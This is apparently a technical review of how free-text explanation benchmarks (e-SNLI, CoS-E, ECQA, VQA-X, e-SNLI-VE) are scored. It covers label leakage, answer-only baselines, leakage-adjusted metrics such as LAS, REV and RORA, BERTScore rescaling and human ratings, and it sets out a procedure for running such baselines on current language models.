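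Published results allow a rough estimate of how many bits an e-SNLI explanation contains. Camburu and colleagues report perplexities of 10.58, 8.95 and 6.1 per token for three of their models. A perplexity of 6.1 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing among 6.1 equally likely ones, which is log2(6.1), or about 2.6 bits. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 15.977 tokens per explanation, so the best of the three models needs about 42 bits per explanation, and the other two need about 51 and 54.

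These figures are code lengths, the number of bits needed to encode the human explanations using a particular model's predictions, rather than the true entropy. A better model would need fewer bits, and the two studies may have counted tokens differently. However, the models were given the premise and hypothesis, which mostly determine the label, so the 42 bits largely exclude the label's contribution. The label supplies at most 1.58 bits, which is only about 3% or 4% of the information in the explanation. Even if a modern model needed half as many bits, the share would stay below 10%.

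The same calculation for CoS-E shows why accuracies are hard to compare when the number of options differs. If all options are equally likely beforehand, 84.84% accuracy with three options implies at least 0.82 bits of shared information, and 68.63% with five options implies at least 0.80. The minimum is almost the same even though the accuracy is 16 points lower, because picking the right option out of five takes more information.

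These bits are about which listed option is correct, so they do not limit what an answer-only baseline could learn from the answer's words.

Overlap scores can also be high when the answer and explanation share no information. One CoS-E explanation is "This word is most relevant". If annotators had written this for every question, an answer-only baseline would match the explanations perfectly, but nobody could work out any of the answers from them.

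### Explanations that help by stating the answer

Explanation-to-label leakage matters most for simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer (a person or another model) predict a model's answer. The simplest measure is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Some researchers, including Wiegreffe and colleagues, measure accuracy against the correct answer instead of the model's answer.

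Large gains on this measure can be misleading, because an explanation that only stated the right answer would produce gains at least as large. When Yao and colleagues added human explanations to T5's input, its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 87.8% on CoS-E 1.0. On ECQA, which has more detailed explanations for the same kind of question, it rose from 57.2% to 98.9%. They concluded that even the CoS-E explanations, which other researchers had criticised, helped models.

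*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of an explanation's help comes from stating the answer. Crowd workers saw an explanation, the answer options and a "cannot tell" choice, but not the question. They picked the right answer for 43% of CoS-E explanations and 78% of ECQA explanations.

The researchers then sorted all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E 1.11 development set by whether they gave away the answer and whether they provided background knowledge. For example, "mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" does both, while "discount shop retail shop" only gives away the answer, "discount store". The table shows the size of each group and the accuracy of a T5 model trained with 5% of the CoS-E explanations.

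| Explanation | Share of explanations | T5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer, no background | 44.80% | 89.0% |
| Gives away the answer, with background | 6.72% | 87.4% |
| Background only | 4.83% | 59.9% |
| Neither | 43.65% | 54.7% |

A T5 model that never received explanations answered 57.0% of the whole set correctly. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from explanations that gave away the answer, whether or not they also taught the reader something.

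Background knowledge may still help more than the table suggests. That group has only 59 questions, and they seem harder than the rest. Sun and colleagues also tested QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how quantities affect each other, where the accompanying facts never give away the answer. Adding those facts raised accuracy from 70.9% to 81.5%.

An explanation can also give away the answer through the order of its sentences. ECQA explanations discuss every option, but always start with the correct one. A model trained on 5% of them reached 93.9% accuracy, which fell to 76.7% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the test explanations. This ordering may explain part of the jump to 98.9% that Yao and colleagues found.

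Explanations like "discount shop retail shop" have both kinds of leakage. They reveal the answer, and a model given the answer could guess much of their wording. In e-SNLI, annotators rarely needed to name the label, so an explanation can point clearly to "contradiction" without sharing any words with it.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a metric that limits how much an explanation can gain by giving away the answer. They trained T5 to act as the observer, sometimes hiding the input or the explanation so that it could make predictions from either one alone. The metric, known as LAS, then has three steps:

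1. For each example, record whether the observer predicts the model's answer correctly from the input and explanation (1 or 0), and subtract the same result for the input alone. The gain is 1, 0 or −1.
2. Put the example in the "leaking" group if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, and in the "non-leaking" group otherwise.
3. Average the gains within each group, then give the two groups equal weight:

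LAS = ½ × (average gain, leaking + average gain, non-leaking)

Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 lower it by 20 points. The ordinary average gain is 7 points, but LAS is −5 because it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight. Leaking explanations therefore still count toward the score, and LAS subtracts only the observer's accuracy when given the input alone.

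The table compares human explanations with those from three T5-based models. Accuracy here is how often the observer correctly predicted the answer from the input and explanation.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI LAS | CoS-E 1.0 accuracy | CoS-E 1.0 LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| Model that writes one explanation for each possible answer | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |
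| Model that answers, then explains its answer | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| Model that explains from the input alone | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |

On CoS-E, the model that answers first had the highest accuracy but a LAS score slightly below zero. The three models' BLEU scores on e-SNLI ranged only from 19.41 to 20.94, so an overlap metric would have shown little difference between them.

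The number of labels affects LAS in two ways. First, an explanation that reveals nothing still ends up in the leaking group about a third of the time with three labels and about a fifth of the time with five, because the observer sometimes guesses correctly. Second, when a small set of labels is easy to recognise, the non-leaking group can become tiny. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of human explanations leak on e-SNLI, so each of the remaining 3% counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

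The observer also misses some leaks. When three of the researchers did the same task on 600 examples, they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classified as non-leaking.

### REV

REV, the metric from Chen and colleagues, compares each explanation with a vacuous one that combines the question and answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If r is the explanation being scored, b the vacuous one and y the answer, then

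REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

g and g′ are two fine-tuned copies of T5, and each expression is the probability that one copy assigns to the answer. REV measures how much usable information about the answer the explanation adds beyond a restatement. It is positive if the explanation makes the answer more likely, close to zero if it adds nothing, and negative if it supports a different answer.

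Chen and colleagues found that LAS and ordinary simulatability both gave vacuous explanations high scores on ECQA, while REV gave them low ones. On 230 examples, REV also ranked human explanations and those from three models in the same order as crowd workers did. Human explanations scored 0.79 on ECQA but 0.24 on CoS-E, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that most CoS-E explanations provide no background.

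The score on e-SNLI was only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the templates that many of its explanations follow. The vacuous explanations could be another reason. Because there are only three labels, each vacuous explanation has to express the relation in words such as "implies" or "contradicts", so the second copy of T5 may already be almost certain of the label. Even an excellent explanation would then add little.

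Jiang and colleagues make a more general version of this objection. They also argue that people judge an explanation after reading the question, whereas REV's models are given only the vacuous statement and the explanation. In their experiment, an explanation that only restated the question had a REV score of 0.436, higher than any human-written explanations they tested.

### RORA

Jiang and colleagues designed RORA to measure what an explanation contributes once a model ignores the parts that give away the answer. If X is the input, R the explanation and R_L its leaking part, the target is

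S(R) = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

which is the usable information about the answer Y in the rest of the explanation, for someone who already has the input. The leaking part is hard to remove cleanly, so RORA approximates this in three stages:

1. **Find the leaking words.** A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and Integrated Gradients identifies the words it relies on most. Jiang and colleagues chose a small model because it is more likely to use shortcuts than reasoning.
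2. **Rewrite them.** A second model fills in those words to suit each possible answer. This creates one edited copy of the dataset for every label, with the correct answers unchanged.
3. **Train an evaluator on all the copies.** A penalty pushes the evaluator towards predictions that work equally well in every copy. The rewritten words suit a different answer in each copy, so they stop being a reliable clue.

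The final score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x), where p is the evaluator's probability for the answer and p₀ is the probability from a model that isn't given the explanation.

Deleting the leaking words would not work as well, because the gap can also be a clue. In English, for example, a blank before the main verb often means that "not" was deleted. Jiang and colleagues found in early experiments that models could exploit this.

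They compared the metrics by adding the answer to human explanations or replacing the explanations. A good metric should give similar scores to the first two columns below and much lower scores to the last two. StrategyQA consists of true-or-false questions such as "Could the Great Wall of China connect the Dodgers to the White Sox?"

| Dataset and metric | Human explanation | Human explanation plus answer | Question and answer restated | "The answer is ..." |
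|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| StrategyQA, REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| StrategyQA, RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| ECQA, LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| ECQA, REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| ECQA, RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

Of the three, only RORA works as intended on both datasets. REV does well on ECQA but gives its highest StrategyQA score to "The answer is ...". Jiang and colleagues suggest that REV does better on ECQA because the answers vary from question to question, so an explanation alone doesn't fully determine the label.

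RORA scores are not comparable between datasets with different numbers of answers. When RORA was run without its three stages, "The answer is ..." scored 0.673 on StrategyQA. That is close to the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), the maximum for a choice between two equally likely answers. For five equally likely answers, the maximum would be 1.61. The human explanations on ECQA could therefore score 1.30, which no StrategyQA explanation could reach if true and false were equally likely.

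RORA would also need many more edited copies when the label space is large. It needs only two for StrategyQA, but would need over a thousand for VQA-X unless researchers limited the alternatives for each question.

The metric's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings of individual explanations, at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. The scores also depend on settings that researchers have to choose. If the penalty in the third stage is too strong, the evaluator stops using useful information as well, and all the scores fall towards zero.

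### Is it a fault for an explanation to give away its answer?

There is a good case that giving away the answer doesn't make an explanation bad. An explanation that fits every answer equally well doesn't explain any of them. Camburu and colleagues deliberately asked for explanations that stand on their own, which naturally point to a label. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E 1.0 leak the label, but they write that "we do not think label leakage means an explanation is bad". Wiegreffe and colleagues go further and treat some association between a model's answer and its explanation as necessary for faithfulness.

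*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) proposes tests for metrics that measure how consistent an explanation is with the model's answer. One requirement is that the bare answer, used as its own explanation, should get the highest score, since nothing can be more consistent with an answer than the answer itself. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, want "The answer is ..." to score close to zero.

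Both requirements make sense because they apply to different qualities. Checking consistency helps catch explanations that support the wrong answer, and a bare answer passes that check perfectly. But people usually want to learn something new from an explanation, and they can't do that from a bare answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency gives only a narrow view of an explanation's quality.

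So leakage is a problem for the metric more than for the explanation. Sun and colleagues' crowd workers judged that 83.3% of a sample of ECQA explanations gave away the answer, but also that 85.8% provided useful background. Penalising every explanation that leaks the answer would therefore reject many useful ones. It is more useful to measure what an explanation offers beyond the answer, as REV and RORA try to do.

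Human ratings have the same problem. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5, and the best predictor of the ratings was whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. But the effect was small. On e-SNLI, explanations averaged 3.21 when the observer could guess the answer and 3.02 when it couldn't.

### Newer measures

Recent work uses large language models as observers, which creates another shortcut. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a biography. On several datasets, the observers were right more than 70% of the time with no explanations, only a task description and the names of the classes. Half of the test examples were ones the classifier had got wrong, so always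 giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. The observers were apparently making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

An existing remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the observer has to learn from the explanations and examples. Poché and colleagues tested this with an empty explanation that only named the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". The empty explanation scored higher than all the real explanation methods of the same type.

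A small number of classes makes this shortcut easy. There are only six ways to match three class names to three anonymous labels, and an observer that works out the right match can go back to classifying the biographies on its own. Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers who hide the class names always include a baseline explanation that only leaks the label.

A similar problem arises when researchers give one model the beginning of another's reasoning to see whether it helps. If that part contains the answer, the model receiving it can copy the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) therefore finds the first segment that states the correct answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also calculates its score without the cases where the answer has already appeared. Neither approach removes the subtler clues that RORA looks for.

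Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid much of the problem by changing what the observer has to predict. The observer sees a question and the model's answer from the start. It then predicts the model's answer to a similar question, such as whether a patient who differs in age also has heart disease. Repeating the first answer adds nothing, because the observer already knows it. The score is

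NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. All the questions had two possible answers, so an observer could often predict correctly by assuming that the model would answer the second question like the first. The formula allows for this by subtracting the accuracy without the explanation. However, depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2's explanation for not swerving a car was a preference against taking active measures, but its answer changed to swerving when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

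Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. These substitutes helped the observers less, even when the other model was stronger. The models' own explanations therefore contained some information about their behaviour that another model's justification of the same answer did not.

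## How should explanation benchmark scores be read beside the baseline?

The simplest way to use an answer-only baseline is to subtract its score from the full model's. e-UG has similar METEOR scores on e-SNLI-VE (19.24) and VQA-X (20.56), but it beats the baseline by 10.49 points on e-SNLI-VE and only 2.59 on VQA-X.

### Subtracting the baseline

| METEOR | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, retrained | 19.24 | 20.56 |
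| Answer only | 8.75 | 17.97 |
| Gain over the baseline | 10.49 | 2.59 |
| Difference between the reported and retrained full model | 0.36 | 1.54 |

The last row shows roughly how much the score can change when somebody else trains the same model. On VQA-X, that difference is more than half as large as the gain. Ambsdorf suggests several causes, including a different random seed, wrongly documented settings and a different way of choosing the final version of the model. If the seed was responsible, any score between the reported and retrained ones could be ordinary variation. All the other versions except the baseline have VQA-X METEOR scores within that range.

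The gain on VQA-X is probably real, because the published model and all five retrained versions that received more than the answer beat the baseline by at least 2.59 points. The size of the gain is much less certain, since using the reported score instead of the retrained one raises it to 4.13 points. If a new model scored one point higher on VQA-X, the difference might come from a real improvement or just a lucky training run. The same uncertainty hardly affects the gain on e-SNLI-VE.

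A gain over the baseline shows that the model used something besides the answer to write its explanations. It doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, or even that the model used the photograph. The version of e-UG that wrote explanations from only the question and answer text gained 3.66 points on VQA-X, more than the full model did, and 10.40 on e-SNLI-VE. To measure what the photograph adds, researchers would need to subtract this version's score instead of the baseline's.

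A small gain doesn't mean that the explanations are bad, either. Plüster and colleagues give a VQA-X example with a photograph of a giraffe. The human explanation is that "it has a long neck and is beige with brown spots", and NLX-GPT wrote that it has a long neck and spots. Anyone could guess this from the word "giraffe", but it is true and is how most people would recognise the animal.

An answer-only baseline would probably write an explanation similar to NLX-GPT's, so subtracting the baseline's score would give NLX-GPT little credit for a good explanation. The subtraction is fair between models that explain the same photograph, because it lowers their scores equally. It also doesn't reward a model for avoiding the obvious reason, since a model can only increase its gain by matching the human explanation more closely. Comparisons between datasets are unfair, however, because a dataset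 with many giraffe photographs leaves less room for a gain. On such a dataset, a high overlap score can't show whether the model needed the photograph.

### Normalising by human agreement

A gain of 2.59 points is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. One solution is to divide it by the gap between the baseline and human agreement, which is the score one person's explanation gets when other people's explanations serve as the references:

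normalised score = (model − baseline) / (human agreement − baseline)

A model scores 0% if it does no better than the baseline and 100% if it matches the references as well as another person does.

Nobody can calculate this for e-UG from the published results, because neither Ambsdorf nor Kayser and colleagues report human agreement on METEOR. For VQA-X, a researcher could easily measure human agreement by scoring one of the three human explanations for each test question against the other two. The researcher would also have to rescore the model and the baseline against the same two references.

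The e-SNLI-VE dataset has only one explanation for most examples, so researchers would have to collect more to measure human agreement. They could borrow some from e-SNLI, but people wrote those for captions rather than photographs. The e-SNLI dataset has the opposite gap, because Camburu and colleagues published human agreement on BLEU but no answer-only score.

The missing figure matters a lot. The table shows e-UG's normalised METEOR score for three invented values of human agreement.

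| Assumed human agreement | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 79% | 64% |
| 26 | 61% | 32% |
| 30 | 49% | 22% |

The VQA-X score is especially sensitive to errors in the three numbers used to compute it. The baseline is close to any plausible value of human agreement, and dividing by that small gap magnifies the errors.

Human agreement is also not a true ceiling, as Camburu and colleagues' BLEU scores show.

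| Source of e-SNLI explanations | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts a label, then explains it | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Model that explains before predicting a label | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| The same, with an attention mechanism | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| People | 22.51 | about 90% |

People scored lower on BLEU than two of the three models, even though far more of their explanations were correct. One likely reason is that models tend to use common wording, which matches many references, while each person words things differently.

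If an answer-only baseline had a BLEU score of 10 on e-SNLI (another invented figure), the normalised score would be 99% for the first model, although only about a third of its explanations were correct, and 141% for the third. The BLEU scores put the three models in the right order, so the mistake is to assume that a model that matches the human agreement score explains as well as a person. A normalised score of 100% means only that a model's wording is as close to the references as another person's would be.

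### Rescaling BERTScore

The answer-only baseline kept over 90% of the full model's raw BERTScore on both datasets because BERTScore values cluster in a narrow range near the top. The metric averages similarities between words, which could in theory be anywhere from −1 to 1. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) reports a much narrower range in practice, possibly because of how language models arrange words in their internal space. The developers note on the software's PyPI page that good and bad examples get very similar scores when the metric uses RoBERTa.

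Zhang and colleagues' solution is to measure how high unrelated sentences score. For each language and each underlying model, they randomly paired sentences from web pages to make a million pairs, then averaged the scores to get a baseline b. The rescaled score is

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Two unrelated sentences now score about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. The formula is the normalised score with random pairs as the baseline and a perfect match in place of human agreement.

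*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what rescaling reveals. The paper compares five language models' answers to Reddit questions with people's replies. To measure how much of each score came from chance, it also pairs every question with a model's answer to a different question.

| BERTScore on Reddit questions | Raw | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, lowest to highest | 85.3 to 86.6 | 19.8 to 26.6 |
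| Answers to the wrong questions | 84.2 | 13.8 |

Answers to the wrong questions got 97% of the best model's raw score, but only 52% of its rescaled score. These figures imply that b, the score for unrelated sentences from the web, was about 82 out of 100.

The mismatched answers still scored 13.8 after rescaling, not zero. Krishnappa and colleagues compared each answer with a median of 14 replies and counted only the best match, which makes chance matches more likely. Answers to forum questions are also probably more alike than random web sentences. The researchers therefore recommend always reporting a random baseline from the same dataset.

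For explanations, the answer-only baseline is stricter still, because it includes both what a model can guess from the answer and any similarity the explanations share, and rescaling with b doesn't remove either of these.

Ambsdorf doesn't give rescaled scores. The value of b depends on the underlying language model, so the 82 from the Reddit experiment doesn't apply to e-UG. Plüster and colleagues report that they followed Kayser and colleagues in using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rather than RoBERTa. The next table uses an assumed b of 70, just to show the effect.

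| BERTScore | e-SNLI-VE, raw | e-SNLI-VE, rescaled | VQA-X, raw | VQA-X, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, retrained | 81.56 | 38.5 | 86.37 | 54.6 |
| Answer only | 75.02 | 16.7 | 83.43 | 44.8 |
| Baseline's share | 92% | 43% | 97% | 82% |

With this b, the baseline's shares are close to the 45% and 87% it reached on METEOR. A different b would change the shares but not which model scored higher. Zhang and colleagues point out that rescaling does not affect rankings or the correlation with human ratings, and that its only purpose is to make the scores easier to read.

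Researchers who subtract the answer-only baseline don't need to rescale BERTScore first. Rescaling subtracts b from both scores and divides the results by 1 − b. The b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the 1 − b cancels in the normalised score, so raw and rescaled BERTScore give the same normalised score.

### Human ratings

People can judge whether an explanation is true of the photograph, which overlap metrics don't measure. For the e-ViL benchmark, Kayser and colleagues asked crowd workers, "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" Workers could answer "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The human-written explanations in VQA-X were rated 66.3% yes, 25.1% weak yes, 4.5% weak no and 4.1% no, for an average score of 84.5 out of 100.

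Workers first had to answer the question or judge the hypothesis themselves, and their ratings didn't count if they got it wrong. They then rated a generated explanation and a human-written one without knowing which was which. For each model and dataset, three workers rated each of 300 examples that the model had answered correctly.

Plüster and colleagues later used nearly the same procedure for OFA-X, which they adapted from a model trained on many image and language tasks.

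| Average rating | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| Human-written, rated in the e-UG study | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| OFA-X | 89.5 | 85.7 | 68.9 |
| Human-written, rated in the OFA-X study | 89.9 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

Human raters scored e-UG's explanations 13 points below the human-written ones on VQA-X, compared with about 7 points below on e-SNLI-VE. They therefore saw considerable room for improvement on VQA-X, where the full model and the answer-only baseline had nearly the same METEOR score.

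The second group of raters was more generous, giving the human-written explanations 5 to 10 points more than the first, so comparing the two models' ratings directly is misleading. On e-SNLI-VE, OFA-X's rating is 16.8 points higher than e-UG's. But e-UG scored 7.3 points below the human-written explanations in its study, and OFA-X scored 0.7 points above those in its own, so the difference relative to human-written explanations is 8 points.

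Plüster and colleagues also asked raters which explanation they preferred. On VQA-X, raters chose OFA-X's explanation 43.9% of the time and the human-written one 31.1%. On e-SNLI-VE, the figures were 41.1% and 34.0%. In the remaining cases, they had no preference. On VCR, raters preferred the human-written explanations by 53.4% to 26.4%.

Human ratings also need an answer-only baseline, because an explanation guessed from the answer alone can get full marks if it happens to be true. Nobody has collected ratings for such a baseline on these datasets.

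The existing ratings set an upper limit on the normalised score. If a model is rated below people, a higher baseline lowers its normalised score, so the score is highest when the baseline is zero. For e-UG, the limits are 85% on VQA-X (71.5 / 84.5) and 90% on e-SNLI-VE. The true scores must be lower unless raters would rate the answer-only explanations at zero. Raters would probably accept many of those explanations on VQA-X, so e-UG's true score there could be much lower than 85%.

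Kayser and colleagues also asked raters to mark what was wrong with each generated explanation. Raters said that, on average across four models, 15.4% of VQA-X explanations and 28.7% of e-SNLI-VE explanations lacked justification. But they marked similar shares as untrue to the image (20.0% and 21.3%). This fits the idea that stock reasons often work on VQA-X.

### Ranking models on one dataset

Subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change the models' ranking, but it can make the differences between them look much larger. The next table uses METEOR scores and human ratings that Plüster and colleagues collected for five models. FME is an earlier model designed to produce faithful explanations.

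| Model | VQA-X METEOR | VQA-X gain | VQA-X human rating | e-SNLI-VE METEOR | e-SNLI-VE gain | e-SNLI-VE human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 19.7 | 1.73 | 65.4 | 14.7 | 5.95 | 59.6 |
| FME | 20.4 | 2.43 | 63.2 | 15.6 | 6.85 | 58.5 |
| e-UG | 22.1 | 4.13 | 71.5 | 19.6 | 10.85 | 68.9 |
| NLX-GPT | 23.1 | 5.13 | 83.2 | 18.8 | 10.05 | 67.4 |
| OFA-X | 24.5 | 6.53 | 89.5 | 18.6 | 9.85 | 85.7 |

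On VQA-X, OFA-X's METEOR score is 24% higher than PJ-X's, but its gain over the baseline is nearly four times PJ-X's gain. The gain better describes how much progress these models have made beyond guessing from the answer, but it is less precise. The 0.7-point difference between PJ-X and FME is less than half the difference between two training runs of e-UG, and raters ranked PJ-X and FME in the opposite order.

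A large gain over the baseline does not necessarily make a dataset good for ranking models. The full models beat the baseline by much more on e-SNLI-VE than on VQA-X, yet METEOR ranks them less well on e-SNLI-VE. It puts OFA-X third there, although raters liked its explanations far more than any other model's, even allowing for the more generous raters. On VQA-X, where the gains are small, METEOR puts the top three models in the same order as the raters did.

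METEOR's correlations with the ratings of individual explanations follow a similar pattern. Squaring them suggests that METEOR accounts for about 19% of the variation in how people rank explanations on VQA-X, but only 3% on e-SNLI-VE and 1% on VCR, where the correlation is 0.113. Even BLEURT, the best of the ten metrics on e-SNLI-VE, had a correlation of 0.208. Averaging over a whole test set removes some of the noise, but OFA-X's low rank on e-SNLI-VE shows that some error remains.

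BERTScore can also mislead. Plüster and colleagues used VCR to train a version of OFA-X with about twice as many parameters. Its BERTScore was slightly lower than the smaller version's (79.5 against 79.8), but its human rating was higher (77.8 against 68.9).

Krishnappa and colleagues found the same split in their Reddit experiment. One metric, which compares whole sentences, easily separated real answers from mismatched ones but gave all five models nearly identical scores. BERTScore's precision did seem to rank the models, but the largest difference between two of them fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09 once the researchers adjusted for answer length. Most of the apparent difference in quality therefore came from length, and subtracting a baseline would not have corrected it. Researchers who compare explanation models should check whether the higher-scoring one simply writes explanations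 closer in length to the references.

The gains in the table also all use Ambsdorf's baseline scores, even though each model's score covers a different set of correctly answered questions. The explanations in some of those sets may be easier to guess. A fairer comparison would score the baseline on exactly the examples that each model explained. Each model would then have its own baseline, and subtracting it could change the models' ranking.

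e-ViL's overall score deals with a different problem. It multiplies the explanation score by the accuracy of the answers, so that a model can't do well by explaining only a few easy examples. This doesn't correct for guessing, because a baseline attached to a good answering model gets the same accuracy. If METEOR is the explanation score, the retrained full model gets 15.9 on VQA-X and the answer-only version gets 14.4, or 90% as much. The gap narrows because the answer-only version happened to give slightly more accurate answers.

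### Averaging across datasets

Averaging raw scores gives a METEOR point the same weight on every dataset. For e-UG, the average over e-SNLI-VE and VQA-X is 19.9, and the two datasets contribute almost equally. The baseline's average is 13.4, so e-UG's average gain is 6.5, about 80% of which comes from e-SNLI-VE.

Suppose one new model beats e-UG by 2 points on VQA-X, and another beats it by 2 points on e-SNLI-VE. Their average scores would be the same, but the first model would increase the gain over the baseline by 77% on VQA-X, while the second would increase it by only 19% on e-SNLI-VE. Averaging the gains would also hide this difference, because both averages would rise by the same amount.

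Averaging normalised scores would account for how much room each dataset leaves above the baseline, but it would also magnify the noise. If human agreement were 26 on both datasets, the 1.54-point difference between the two runs of e-UG on VQA-X would change its normalised score by 19 percentage points, while the corresponding difference on e-SNLI-VE would change it by 2 percentage points. Random variation on VQA-X could then determine which model had the highest average.

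Until researchers have measured human agreement and repeated the training runs, it is safer to report each dataset separately, with the full score next to the answer-only score. VQA-X has a full score of 20.56 and a baseline of 17.97, while e-SNLI-VE has a full score of 19.24 and a baseline of 8.75. Averaging the full scores to 19.9 would hide that the gain over the baseline is 2.59 points on VQA-X and 10.49 on e-SNLI-VE.

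## How can the check be run on current language models?

A researcher can have a model explain answers with no other information, then have the same model explain them with the full input. Nobody appears to have published an answer-only run on a current language model. With greedy decoding and the annotated answers, the model would need to generate only 272 sentences for the VQA-X test set and three for e-SNLI-VE.

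### The procedure

1. Count the distinct answers and calculate their entropy, using the answers that the models will actually receive.

2. Build the baseline by fine-tuning a model on pairs of answers and human explanations, or by prompting it with the answer. A prompted model needs a new conversation for each answer, so that no question, photograph or earlier output remains in its context. Add a version with no input at all for comparison.

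3. Give the full-input model the same answers. Correct answers test the explanations alone, while predicted answers test the system as people would use it. With predicted answers, every version should explain one saved set of predictions, because otherwise the versions will cover different examples. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has a suitable prompt, which asks for a label and then inserts it into a request to explain the choice. The prompt in *EVADE* (2025) supplies a label but lets the model decline to explain one it considers false. Researchers who allow this should report the refusals, since leaving them out could make the remaining examples unusually easy.

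4. Fix the decoding and the length of the explanations. Greedy decoding is simplest, but some models don't allow it. For example, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, had to use a temperature of 1 for OpenAI's reasoning models, which makes the output partly random. In that case, it is better to average the scores of several outputs than to pick the best one.

5. Repeat the training with several seeds. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained one model three times on the same data and got scores of 64.2, 71.8 and 66.0. For a prompted model, the wording should vary instead. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, listed the three e-SNLI-VE labels in all six possible orders, and their model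 gave the same answer every time for only about half of the examples.

6. Score both models with the same metric and references, then collect human ratings without telling the raters which model wrote what. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) has two useful questions: whether all the details fit the image, and whether the explanation rules out the other answers. Each rater should see an answer-only sentence no more than once. Someone who has read "A man is a person" five times will know where it came from.

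7. Report the results separately for yes-or-no answers, numbers, and named objects or activities, since an average can hide large differences between them.

The same prompts work for the other partial-input baselines, such as the question with the answer.

### Training the baseline or prompting it

A prompted model can explain the answer "surfing" by mentioning waves and a board, even if it has never seen VQA-X. GPT-2 had some of this knowledge before Ambsdorf fine-tuned it, but a current model has much more. The additional knowledge should raise the answer-only baseline most for rare answers.

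To measure how much a model gains from knowing what the answer words mean, a researcher could fine-tune one copy on the answers as words and another on arbitrary codes, such as "812" for "surfing", and compare their scores. Using this knowledge is fair, because a person could make the same guess, but a score that depends on it reflects the model as much as the dataset.

A current model may also have seen the dataset during training, since VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE have been public for years. Asadi and colleagues found that, without the images, Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly when the prompt named the benchmark. They took this as a sign that models learn the patterns of public datasets.

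Memorisation could raise the baseline, but it may raise the full-input model's score more. Hundreds of examples can share the answer "yes", so the answer alone rarely identifies one of them, while the question and photograph often do. Memorisation could therefore exaggerate the gap between the two models. The best test is to collect new explanations for new photographs with the same answers and see whether both scores fall. Another option is to use a model with public training data, which is partly why Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) chose T5-Large and OLMo-7B in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*.

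Leaving out examples has the opposite effect, because the prompt then doesn't show the model how the annotators wrote. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) shows the difference for an e-SNLI item about a man reading a paper by a pay phone. Without examples, Gemma2-9B explained in 25 words why he must be standing and holding the paper. With examples, it wrote only that the man "is reading a paper, which could be a newspaper".

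Pitta and colleagues report that fine-tuning Llama 3.2 Vision on e-SNLI-VE raised its BERTScore precision from 0.855 to 0.897, but its recall only from 0.878 to 0.887. Before fine-tuning, the model's explanations already covered most of what the references contained and lost points mainly for wording that the references lacked.

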